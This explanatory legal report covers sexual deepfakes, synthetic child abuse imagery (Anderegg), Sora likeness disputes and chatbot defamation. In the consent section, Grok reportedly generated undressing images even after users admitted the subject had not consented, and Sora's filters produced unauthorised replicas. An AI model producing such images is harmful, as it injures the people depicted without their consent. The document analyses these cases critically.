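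The drawback is that some harmful pictures are not covered. A classmate who is recognisable in a pornographic cartoon may suffer badly, and her injury is also defined by the picture's content, but neither the criminal offence nor the proposed right to sue would help her.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves more room for argument because it has no clause on labels. A defendant could argue that a reasonable person who views a picture "as a whole", including a large AI logo across one corner, can distinguish it from an authentic image. A prosecutor could answer that only the depiction of the person has to be indistinguishable from an authentic one, and that the logo is not part of that depiction. The prosecutor's reading fits the law's purpose better, since otherwise anyone could avoid prosecution by adding a logo, but the wording does not settle the question.

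On either reading, a synthetic-media detector is of little use in applying the test. The standard is how a picture looks to a reasonable person, and software can identify a picture as AI-made even when every human viewer would take it for a photograph.

### Offences in England and Wales

The law in England and Wales, which excluded fake images until 2023, now goes further than American federal law. Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent, or threatening to, is an offence even if the image is AI-generated. According to Ofcom, creating such an image or asking for one to be created has also been an offence since 6 February 2026. A person can therefore commit a crime by having a chatbot undress a colleague in an image, even if they show it to nobody.

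The Sexual Offences Act also defines an intimate image more broadly than the American statute, including images of breasts, buttocks or genitals covered only by underwear or visible through transparent clothing. Some of the pictures Engadget describes, of women in transparent bikinis or plastic wrap, would probably qualify, though an ordinary bikini is a harder case. The basic sharing offence requires no intent to cause harm. It depends on whether the person depicted consented and whether the sharer reasonably believed they had. The Act also requires realism, since a computer-made image must appear to be a photograph or film.

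### Consent and the generator

A generator such as Grok has the user's prompt, the uploaded photograph and its own output, which is more than a platform has when it receives only the finished file. Classifiers can check whether the prompt asks for the removal of clothes, whether the photograph contains a real-looking face, and whether the output shows nudity or much more skin than the original did.

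*Grok'd*, from the Centre for Information Resilience, found dozens of near-identical, copied prompts whose only purpose was to undress or sexualise people in photographs. More than half of the requests it collected used similar or repeated wording. Filtering prompts for common phrases could have stopped many of these requests. Such a filter would be easy to build, though also fairly easy to evade.

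None of these checks can establish whether the person pictured consented. A woman might upload her own photograph to see herself in a bikini, and a stranger might upload the same photograph with the same prompt and get the same picture. Musk presumably consented to the bikini picture of himself that he posted.

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, agreeing to the creation of an image, or sending it to one person, does not establish consent to its publication, so publishing an image can be a crime even when keeping it on a phone is lawful. A user's claim that the subject consented is of limited help, because a user who wants the image can lie. An admission that the subject has not consented is much more reliable, so Grok's compliance after such an admission in the Reuters tests is hard to excuse.

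A generator that cannot determine consent can still decide sensibly. Let *q* be the probability that the person depicted has not consented, *h* the harm of making the image in that case, and *b* the benefit of making it when the person has consented. Refusing does more good than harm on average when

*qh > (1 − q)b*, or equivalently *q > b / (b + h)*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the harm to an unwilling subject is 20 times the benefit to a willing one. The generator should then refuse whenever *q*, the probability that the subject is unwilling, exceeds 1/21, or just under 5%. For requests to undress a person in an uploaded photograph, *q* is surely far higher. This supports a blanket refusal such as the one X announced on 14 January, even though it will turn away some people who want pictures of themselves. A generator could turn away fewer of them by verifying that the user is the person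 in the photograph.

Platforms face the same problem later, with less information. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, reported several Grok images of herself to X. According to *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions*, by the campaign group National Center on Sexual Exploitation, X removed some and replied that others broke no rule, although she had consented to none of them. Her report told X that she had not consented, which no classifier could have determined from the images.

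### Tracing the person who made the request

The findings in the DEFIANCE Act note that victims may be unable to determine who created an image. Information about an image's origin is useful here because victims can do little with a right to sue if they can't identify a defendant.

An image on X was often easy to trace to the user who requested it, because users made their requests to Grok's account in public. That connection is lost once somebody saves the image and posts it on another site. If the image carried a watermark with an identifier, investigators could trace it to the generator, then use the generator's records to find the account that made the request. Those records are especially valuable in England and Wales, where the request itself can now be a crime. In early January, X's Safety account warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences,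 as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports.

Engadget complained that limiting image editing to paying users turned the problem into a premium feature. That is a fair criticism of the limit as prevention, but paying users leave billing details, which are harder to fake than a username and can help identify them. Tracing works only when the company keeps its records and discloses them to investigators or a court. It fails when someone runs an open model at home, because no company has a record of the request.

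## Abuse images with no real child: United States v. Anderegg

A photograph of child sexual abuse and an AI-generated image of it can look exactly alike. Keeping either at home is illegal in Britain. In the United States, knowingly keeping the photograph at home is a crime, but people in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin may have a constitutional right to keep the generated image there. This follows from a ruling on 25 August 2026 by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for those states. Judge Lee (2026) explained in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* that Supreme Court precedent required this result, although the judges had "some concerns about the lines these cases draw".

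### Real children and imaginary ones

American law separates the two pictures because the Supreme Court based its rules on what happens to the child in front of the camera. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court upheld a state law against distributing sexual performances by children under 16, which a lower court had struck down for covering material that was not obscene. The Court held that a state may ban child sexual abuse material (CSAM) whether or not it is obscene. As Lee recounts, most of its reasons concerned how such material is made. The images are a permanent record of a child's abuse, their circulation adds to the injury, and the money from sales gives people a motive to abuse more children.

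Possession at home raised a separate problem. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court ruled that a state cannot punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), a man with four sexual photographs of adolescents claimed the same right and lost. The Court had not accepted Georgia's aim of protecting a viewer's mind as a reason to reach into his home, but it did accept Ohio's aim of protecting children by destroying the market for pictures of their abuse.

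The harm in *Ferber* and *Osborne* is mostly defined by provenance, since it depends on whether a real child was involved. The disclosure test gives the wrong result here, as it does for stolen private photographs.

In 1996, Congress then extended the ban to any picture that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, including computer-generated ones. The Supreme Court struck that provision down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). It said *Ferber* had been about the "production of the work, not its content", and nobody abuses a child to produce a wholly synthetic picture. The government could not defend the provision as an obscenity law either, because it covered pictures that were not obscene.

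In 2003 Congress passed a narrower law, section 1466A of the federal criminal code. It bans obscene depictions of minors engaging in sexually explicit conduct and states that the minor need not exist. A prosecutor no longer has to prove where the picture came from, only that its content is obscene. But *Stanley* protects the possession of obscenity at home, and Congress could not change that by statute.

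### The Seventh Circuit's decision

In October 2023, Meta reported an Instagram user who appeared to have sent AI-generated abuse images to a minor. Investigators linked the account to Steven Anderegg, whose résumé described him as a software engineer with AI experience. Prosecutors allege that he made hundreds of photorealistic images on his laptop with Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring such material to a child under 16. They conceded that the images show no actual child and cannot be linked to one. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed.

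The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines. The trial judge had already pointed out that the films in *Stanley* almost certainly had too. The government also argued that *Stanley* covers only obscene material showing adults. Lee saw no basis for this, since the decision depended on where the films were, not on what they showed. The government's remaining argument was that obscene synthetic images endanger real children just as the photographs in *Osborne* did. In 2002, the Supreme Court had rejected each of the reasons the government gave for this claim, and the three judges unanimously upheld the dismissal.

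The ruling covers only Anderegg's possession at home, and he still faces the production, distribution and transfer charges. *Stanley* does not give anyone a right to sell, import or transport obscene material. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction under the same statute for receiving obscene anime images, although no real child appeared in them. *Stanley* protects the home rather than the material, so prosecutors can, oddly, try Anderegg for making pictures that they cannot punish him for keeping there.

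In a separate opinion, which Judge Kolar joined, Lee asked the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arises. Lee recalled Justice Thomas's 2002 warning that the government might have a compelling reason to regulate some otherwise lawful images if technology ever made it impossible to prove that children in abuse images were real.

Several commentators want the Supreme Court to act. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the justices of 2002 could not have imagined AI-generated CSAM at today's scale, and that the Court should at least reconsider their reasoning. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, calls on the Court to clarify the law. The government had until 23 November to seek Supreme Court review, unless it obtained an extension or asked the Seventh Circuit to rehear the case. There was no public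 sign of a petition by early December, though news of one can lag behind the Court's docket.

Seaton's lawyers did petition the Court in March. But the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) describes the image in that case as a hand-drawn cartoon of no real or real-looking person. A cartoon would give the justices little occasion to decide what follows when investigators can't tell a synthetic picture from a photograph.

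### The arguments for a wider ban

Nobody in the case disputed that offenders use sexual images to groom children. When Congress passed the 1996 law, it found that the risk was "the same" whether the images showed real or computer-generated children. In effect, Congress called grooming a content-defined harm. The Supreme Court objected to the remedy, because the government may not ban material for adults on the grounds that it could reach children or make a crime more likely at some indefinite time. The government can still punish the grooming, and Anderegg's charges include sending such pictures to a child.

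A related argument is that people who view synthetic abuse images may come to regard real abuse as normal. Lee reviewed some of the research and found it inconclusive. In a 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission, 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in other aggravating conduct before or during the offence. This shows that possession and such conduct often occur together, but not that the images cause the conduct. The Commission reported in 2012 that most research suggests viewing such material does not by itself cause people to commit sex offences. The Supreme Court left open the possibility that the government could show a stronger and more direct connection, but in *Anderegg* the government offered no new evidence of one.

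The government also said that a ban would shrink the market for real abuse images. In 2002 the Court had thought it more plausible that synthetic images would shrink that market, because few people would risk prison by abusing a child if a computer could supply an equivalent picture. That reasoning assumes that offenders don't care whether the abuse was real, but some probably do and wouldn't accept a synthetic picture as a substitute.

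A newer argument tries to link synthetic images to real victims through the generator's training data. Lee's separate opinion cites researchers who found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset for training image generators, and suggests that demand for AI-generated images could therefore affect demand for real ones. The child-protection group PACT makes a similar point in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, writing that such images are "not created in a vacuum". The effect on demand seems weak when a company collects abuse images by accident while copying much of the web, since nobody abuses a child to supply it. It would be stronger if someone sought out real abuse images for training. In both cases, the argument depends on how the generator was trained, which the picture doesn't show. The government did not raise this argument in *Anderegg*, and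 the court had no evidence to assess it.

The remaining argument concerns the burden on investigators, and AI has strengthened it more than the others. If synthetic images look real, police may spend time searching for children who don't exist, and a defendant with real abuse images can claim that they are synthetic. The Court answered in 2002 that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech. That principle is as sound as it was then, but following it now makes investigators' work harder. Unlike the other arguments, this one also depends on detection technology. A reliable way to tell real images from synthetic ones would remove most of the burden, and with it much of this reason for a ban.

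### Altered pictures of real children

Someone can also make a sexual image by altering an innocent photograph of a real child. These "morphed" pictures fall between a recording of abuse and a wholly invented scene, and a separate clause of the 1996 law covers them. Nobody challenged that clause in *Free Speech Coalition*, so the Court did not rule on it, but it observed that such pictures "implicate the interests of real children".

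Lower courts have disagreed about how far that interest goes. In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), the Fifth Circuit upheld a federal conviction for morphed images, partly because they can damage an identifiable child's reputation and emotional well-being. New Hampshire's highest court had earlier reversed convictions under a state law in *State v. Zidel* (2008) because the defendant had only possessed the pictures, and the court saw no harm to the children while the pictures stayed private. *The First Amendment and Child Exploitation* (2025), a law review note, compares state and federal approaches and proposes basing the rule on human dignity.

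A dignity rule fits the injury better than *Ferber*. Nobody abused the child to make the picture, but she suffers the same content-defined harm as the adults in sexual deepfakes. Some of the pictures that Grok made in January were of this kind. Report Remove, a British service that helps children, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about images that children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may not have involved AI.

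American law now treats the different kinds of picture as follows.

| Picture | Sharing it | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of a real child's abuse | Illegal, whether or not it is obscene (*Ferber*) | Illegal (*Osborne*) |
| Altered picture of an identifiable child | Illegal under federal law | Illegal under federal law; *Zidel* went the other way on a state law |
| Wholly synthetic and obscene | Illegal (section 1466A) | Protected in the Seventh Circuit (*Anderegg*) |
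| Wholly synthetic and not obscene | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) |

AI can also alter a recording of real abuse, so correctly finding that AI helped make an image does not show that no child was harmed. NCMEC, the American clearing house to which companies must report suspected CSAM, describes offenders who use AI on old abuse images to make new ones of the same victims. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 145,000 reports in 2025 of people using AI tools on an existing CSAM file, and about 37,000 of people who possessed AI-generated CSAM or tried to make it by uploading a file and writing a prompt.

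### The law in Britain and the EU

In England and Wales, the *Protection of Children Act 1978* has covered "pseudo-photographs" since 1994. These are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made, and the child need not exist. Possessing one is a crime, even at home. A 2009 law also covers some drawings and cartoons, which avoids the gap left by the realism requirement for sexual deepfakes of adults.

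The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse also told member states to criminalise realistic images of children who do not exist. But it let them exempt people who made such images only for their own private use, if they used no real abuse material and there was no risk of the images spreading. This exemption is close to the result in *Anderegg*, but more lenient in one respect, because it can cover making the images as well as possessing them. In March 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and has them taken down, objected to this kind of leniency. Its *Charity urges for 'zero tolerance' of 'dangerous' AI child sexual abuse* (2026) called on EU lawmakers to criminalise every form of AI-generated abuse material in the new rules they were preparing.

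The British approach defines the harm by content, so prosecutors don't have to prove that a child is real, and defendants can't argue that a picture is only AI. It also allows the state to imprison someone for a private picture of an invented person. Anyone who believes that only harm to an actual child can justify punishing possession will think this goes too far.

### Known files and new ones

The figures from both organisations measure what people find and report, not how much exists. The IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to its *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos grew much faster than the total. *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (YJLC, 2026), a summary by a youth justice charity, reports 3,443 videos, an increase of 26,385%, which implies only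 13 in 2024. *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026) notes that 65% of these videos fell into the most severe category in British law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI.

NCMEC's totals are larger and easier to misread. It received 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected CSAM in training data, and they contained nothing police could act on. A later version of NCMEC's page puts the 2025 figure at more than 400,000, apparently because it excludes Amazon's reports. That is still about six times the 2024 figure, although some of the increase may come from companies searching more thoroughly.

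Most platforms look for CSAM by hash matching, which works well because the same files circulate for years. In NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, only 48% of the 29.4 million images and 28% of the 26.3 million videos that companies submitted were unique. Pictures of one child's abuse have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. By the end of 2025, the list held more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to use it.

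Hash matching works equally well on synthetic files once they are on a list. But a speaker in Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM* explains that platforms could rely on matching because new material used to appear slowly.

For new files a platform needs an output classifier, which estimates whether a picture is sexual and whether the person in it looks like a child. These estimates don't depend on whether the child exists, so the classifier is well suited to British law, under which legality depends almost entirely on appearance. The classifier can't settle an American obscenity case, because the jury has to apply community standards and consider whether the work has serious value. It can also mistake a young-looking adult for a child, so a person should review its findings before anyone accuses a user of a crime.

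### Finding the victims and choosing the charge

Even where real and AI-generated abuse images are both illegal, police need to know which are real, because a new recording may show a child who is still in danger. Companies give them little help. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the reporting companies marked just over 11,000. The reporting form has had a box for marking AI-generated material since October 2023. Many companies may never have tried to fill it in, so the gap doesn't prove that their detectors are poor.

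A synthetic-media detector could help police sort the files, but using it to discard files would be dangerous. Suppose police receive 1,000 new files, 100 recording real abuse and 900 synthetic, and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would label 140 files real, 95 of them correctly. Officers who started with those 140 would reach most of the children much sooner. If they never opened the other 860, they would miss five recordings of real abuse. Offenders could make this worse by disguising real recordings as computer-generated ones, a danger that both NIST and Lee, in a separate opinion, mention.

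A synthetic picture can also lead investigators to a child who needs help. NCMEC reports that investigators have identified more than 275 victims of AI-generated CSAM, and that many of the offenders knew the child and had direct access to them. An officer who set a picture aside because AI had made it could miss such a case.

In the United States, whether a picture shows a real child also determines the charge. Hyde explains in *Prosecuting the Simulacrum* that a prosecutor who can show that a picture depicts an actual minor in sexual activity does not have to prove that it is patently offensive or appeals to a prurient interest. If there is no real child, the prosecutor has to prove obscenity and, in the Seventh Circuit, cannot charge possession at home at all. In *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, Pfefferkorn expects platforms to report both kinds of material without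 distinguishing them, which would leave prosecutors and courts to tell them apart.

A detector's score is weak evidence that the child in an image is real, because the prosecutor has to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt and the defendant can point to the detector's error rate. An identified victim is much better evidence. If a file's hash matches a recording whose victim police have already found, the match shows that the child is real without any analysis of the pixels.

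## Digital replicas that deceive nobody: Sora and likeness law

Images of real people can do harm even when they deceive nobody and contain nothing sexual. On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes realistic video with sound from a written prompt, and an app for sharing the results. Every video carried a moving Sora logo and content credentials. Within three weeks an estate, an actors' union and several families had objected to the app's *digital replicas*, realistic computer-made versions of a real person's face or voice.

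Michigan Public (2025) describes videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from the police and making racist remarks. King died in 1968, so few viewers can have mistaken them for real footage. Fortune (2025) reports that his daughter Bernice King still objected to the use of his image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way. Zelda Williams knew that the videos people sent her of her late father, the actor Robin Williams, were AI-generated, and she asked people to stop sending them.

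Some users removed the logo before reposting videos elsewhere, but a logo that nobody could remove would not have answered either daughter's complaint.

### Complaints and OpenAI's response

On 16 October OpenAI and the King estate announced a pause on videos of King, which they called "disrespectful depictions". According to CP24 (2025), OpenAI said there were strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness. OpenAI also let representatives of other dead people opt out.

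OpenAI's policy for living people had been the reverse. Users could record their own face and voice in a feature called "cameo" and choose who could put them in videos. Filters were supposed to block videos of all other living people, but they did not always work. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA (2025) said in a joint statement on 20 October with OpenAI, the actor Bryan Cranston and three talent-agency groups that Sora 2 had generated Cranston's voice and likeness "without consent or compensation". OpenAI expressed regret and strengthened its filters. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that Cranston spoke of performers whose "work and identity" others could misuse. The complaint was about permission and pay, which a label would not have provided.

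OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives the closing dates as 26 April for the app and website and 24 September for the API, which lets other companies' software use the model. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora used a great deal of computing power while OpenAI wanted to concentrate on other products, so the likeness disputes were apparently not the main reason for the closure.

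### Appropriation and false endorsement

American courts dealt with similar complaints long before AI. The *right of publicity*, which is mostly state law, lets people control the commercial use of their identity. The plaintiff must usually show that the defendant used her identity to its own advantage without her consent, and that this injured her. It doesn't matter what the audience believed. For *false endorsement*, a separate claim under the Lanham Act (the federal trademark law), the plaintiff must show that people are likely to think she sponsored or approved the product.

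One of the clearest examples involved King's estate. A company was selling plastic busts of him without permission. Although nobody could have mistaken a bust for King, Georgia's highest court held in 1982 that his right of publicity had survived his death and passed to his heirs.

In *White v. Samsung* (1992), an advertisement showed a robot in a wig and gown beside a game-show board, and a federal appeals court let the presenter Vanna White take her claim to a jury. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), a television station broadcast real footage of a performer's entire human-cannonball act, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the station. The robot and the footage had very different provenance, but the plaintiffs' complaints were much the same. Appropriation is therefore close to a content-defined harm if consent is held constant, while false endorsement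 is defined by provenance.

Unauthorized use of a person's voice and false endorsement often occur together. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), a snack company hired an impersonator to imitate the singer Tom Waits's gravelly voice in a radio advertisement. The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the use of his voice, plus $100,000 for false endorsement. The appeals court upheld both claims but struck out the $100,000 because it compensated Waits twice for the same loss.

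Publicity law fits the Sora videos imperfectly because it developed mainly around advertising and merchandise. Someone who posts a joke video of King isn't selling anything, and some states don't recognise publicity rights after death. Newer laws on digital replicas therefore cover sharing a replica, even when nothing is sold.

### Three likeness laws

The broadest American proposal is the NO FAKES Act, which would give everyone a federal right over replicas of their voice and appearance. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, and as of August BillTrack50 (2026) showed it on the Senate calendar with no action since 24 June. The details here come from the substitute text drafted by the bill's lead sponsors, Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn (US Senate, *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, 2026).

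Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, added the voice, real or simulated, to a state law that already protected names, photographs and likenesses. It also extended liability beyond advertising and to tools whose primary purpose is to produce a person's likeness or voice without permission. According to the sponsors' summary in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, the NO FAKES Act would pre-empt only future state laws. Tennessee's law would therefore probably survive.

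The Danish government's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* was due to take effect in July 2026. In February, however, the European Commission asked for changes and questioned whether intellectual property law was the right tool, according to Preiss's *EU asks Denmark to revise deepfake draft law* (2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October and hopes it will apply from the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The table gives the earlier draft's wording, but the October bill has much the same exception for satire, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

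| | NO FAKES Act | ELVIS Act | Danish draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Highly realistic, computer-generated versions of an identifiable person's voice or appearance | A person's name, photograph, likeness or voice, including a simulated voice | Realistic digital imitations of a person's physical characteristics, such as appearance or voice |
| Who may consent | The person, by signed licence; after death, heirs or others who hold the right | The person; after death, heirs or others who hold the right | The person imitated; protection lasts until 50 years after death |
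| Main exceptions | News, documentary, biography, commentary, satire and parody | News, commentary, satire, parody and portrayals of people as themselves, as far as the First Amendment protects them | Caricature, satire, parody and social criticism, unless the imitation is seriously harmful misinformation |
| Is a disclaimer a defence? | No, expressly | No clause on disclaimers | No exception for labelled imitations |

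The American bill requires consent and also limits it. A living adult's licence can last at most ten years and must include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. After death the right lasts ten years, and heirs who keep using the likeness publicly can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death. King's estate would have to register within 90 days of the law taking effect and show recent authorised use, and its right could then last until 2038.

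The bill's definition of a replica also depends on provenance. A computer must have generated the voice or image, and the person must not have performed in the recording (or someone must have materially altered the performance). A lookalike could insult King's memory just as badly, but the bill would not apply to him. A watermark could therefore help King's estate prove part of its case, even though the person who posted the video could not use it as a defence.

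### Laws that accept a disclaimer

Other lawmakers have treated replicas mainly as a form of deception. France makes it a crime to share AI-generated images or speech of a person without consent, but only if it is neither obvious nor expressly stated that the material is artificial, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). Its separate offence for sexual deepfakes has no such exemption. New York's law on dead performers, as first enacted in 2020, let film-makers avoid liability for certain replicas by stating conspicuously that nobody had authorised the replicas.

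Under rules like these, most of the King videos would probably have been lawful as long as they kept their logo. That is defensible if the rules are meant to prevent false beliefs, but it gives King's family no control over his image.

Stampe's experience involves both harms. Someone turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She told B.T. that seeing this done to her own face and body crossed a line, even if the video ended with the word "satire", and that in the worst case someone might think it was really her. A label could deal with the second worry. The public seems to want both harms addressed. In Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025), 84% of Americans supported protection from unauthorised replicas, and the same share wanted clear labels on AI-generated posts.

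### Satire and biography

People could easily use a right to forbid realistic portrayals to block unflattering ones. Heirs have reason to prefer a respectful film about their father to an accurate one, and politicians would rather not be portrayed in comedy sketches. The American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a technology trade group, opposed the NO FAKES Act, and critics warned of a "heckler's veto", according to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*. Three Republican senators who let the bill through committee also raised First Amendment concerns, as Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports.

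As written, the bill's exceptions answer much of this objection. In 2018 a California appeals court rejected the actress Olivia de Havilland's suit over a television drama in which another actress played her. A producer who used a replica of de Havilland instead could rely on the bill's exception for biography, which allows some fictionalisation, unless the replica created a false impression that the work was an authentic recording in which she took part. A clear notice would help the producer avoid that impression, even though the bill rejects disclaimers as a general defence. It would also help a teacher who recreated a King speech that nobody had filmed.

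The exception for satire is harder to apply. It covers "bona fide" satire and parody used consistently with the public interest, and judges would have to decide whether a video of King stealing groceries comments on anything or just uses a famous face for a joke. Stampe concedes that the line will also be hard to draw in Denmark, and would leave it to the courts. The Danish draft adds another uncertainty, because satire loses its protection if it is misinformation that seriously threatens other people's rights or interests. The think tank Justitia objected that Danish law does not clearly define misinformation, and an MP raised this concern with the minister in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*.

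Platforms would make most of these decisions, and the bill's procedure favours the person who complains. A complainant signs a notice stating in good faith that the replica is unauthorised and that no exception applies. The person who posted the video can object, but must provide a notarised signature and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform may still choose not to restore the video. A platform that ignores its duties may have to pay up to $750,000 per work. Complainants who knowingly misstate the facts, or don't consider the exceptions in good faith, owe at least $25,000 for each notice. That should deter some abuse, but a comedian with a good defence may still give up before reaching a court.

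### Matching faces and recording consent

A person can object to a replica only if they know it exists. SAG-AFTRA's national executive director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told NPR (2025) that rightsholders could not feasibly find every use of their material. Searching for AI-made video would not help much, because it would return millions of clips of invented people, cats and landscapes.

*Likeness matching* starts from the face or voice instead. YouTube began offering a version to some creators in October 2025. A creator submits an identity document and a short video of their face, and YouTube's software searches other people's uploads for it. The creator reviews the matches and can request removal. This works however someone made the video, but it also finds genuine clips of the creator, so a synthetic-media detector can help sort the results. Matching also reduces privacy, because people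 must hand over biometric data, and it does not protect anyone who has not enrolled.

The NO FAKES Act requires less than this. After a valid notice, a platform that hosts user uploads must remove the reported item and any later copies that hash matching finds, but it need not remove new videos of the same person.

A match cannot show whether the person agreed, so the platform also needs a record of consent. Sora kept one through its cameo feature and checked it before making a video. The NO FAKES Act would create a public directory of registered rights in dead people's likenesses. A film-maker could use it to find out whom to ask, but not what the heirs had already allowed. A useful register has to include the permitted uses, since an actor who licenses her face for one film has not agreed to appear in an advertisement. The default when no choice is recorded also matters. OpenAI required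 consent from living people but allowed videos of dead people by default, so grieving families had to find the videos and then ask OpenAI to stop.

### Marks and implied endorsement

A mark is more useful when a replica implies approval. If a copy of an actor recommends a dental plan, viewers may buy it because they trust her, and a notice that she never endorsed it could prevent that. An "AI-generated" label would not tell viewers whether she agreed, because actors also license their replicas for genuine advertisements. A content credential signed by the actor or her agent could help show whether she did. Even with a truthful notice, the advertiser would still be using her face to sell the plan, and under the NO FAKES Act a company that did so knowingly would owe her at least $25,000.

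## False statements about people by chatbots

A chatbot can damage a person's reputation without imitating their face or voice. In 2023 Brian Hood, the mayor of an Australian shire, complained that ChatGPT had described him as a criminal who went to prison over a bribery scandal. He had actually reported the scandal, according to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of five such disputes. Hood's lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the error, but he never sued. Anyone who asked ChatGPT about him knew that a machine had written the answer, so they would have learned nothing new from an "AI-generated" label.

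### What a plaintiff has to prove

The legal claim for this kind of injury is defamation. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) lists five elements under Delaware law: a defamatory statement, publication to a third party, a reference to the plaintiff, the third party's understanding that the statement is defamatory, and injury. Publication requires only that one other person receive the statement, so an answer in a private chat can count.

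American plaintiffs generally also have to prove that the statement was false and that the defendant was at fault. Private people usually need to prove only negligence. Public officials and public figures have to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, which American courts call *actual malice*. In England and Wales, the defendant has to prove that the statement was substantially true.

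Readers can't tell whether a statement is false from its wording or its author alone, because that depends on the facts. "The mayor went to prison for bribery" is true of some mayors but false of Hood. The same false statement would hurt Hood at least as much in a newspaper, so most of the harm is defined by content. Authorship matters mainly because readers trust some authors more than others, and much of the argument in court is about how far readers trust chatbots.

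### Walters v. OpenAI

On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights website, used ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and already had the complaint. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), he first pasted parts of it into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new conversation and pasted only a link. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet. When Riehl entered the link again, it summarized an embezzlement case that did not exist. When he tried once more, it named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host and friend of Riehl's, and described him as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, posts Walters had never held.

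OpenAI warned below the text box that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and its terms of use instructed users to check its output. Riehl had also seen ChatGPT invent things before. He searched for news of the case and called the head of the foundation. Within about an hour and a half he knew the accusation was false, and he never published it.

Walters sued anyway, and Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, as the ABA Journal reported. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), gives three grounds for the ruling.

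The first was that the output had no defamatory meaning. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact, given the warnings, ChatGPT's statement that it could not open the link, and its training cutoff, which predated the lawsuit. Riehl had also said he did not believe it.

Walters also failed to show fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful AI company would have done differently, and he did not rebut an expert who praised OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a program it knew would make things up. Cason replied that this would make developers liable for every error, however careful they had been. She also treated Walters as a public figure on gun rights, and he had no evidence of actual malice.

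Walters admitted in his deposition that the output had not harmed him. He could not recover punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction. By 15 November 2026, 報新聞 had found no report of an appeal.

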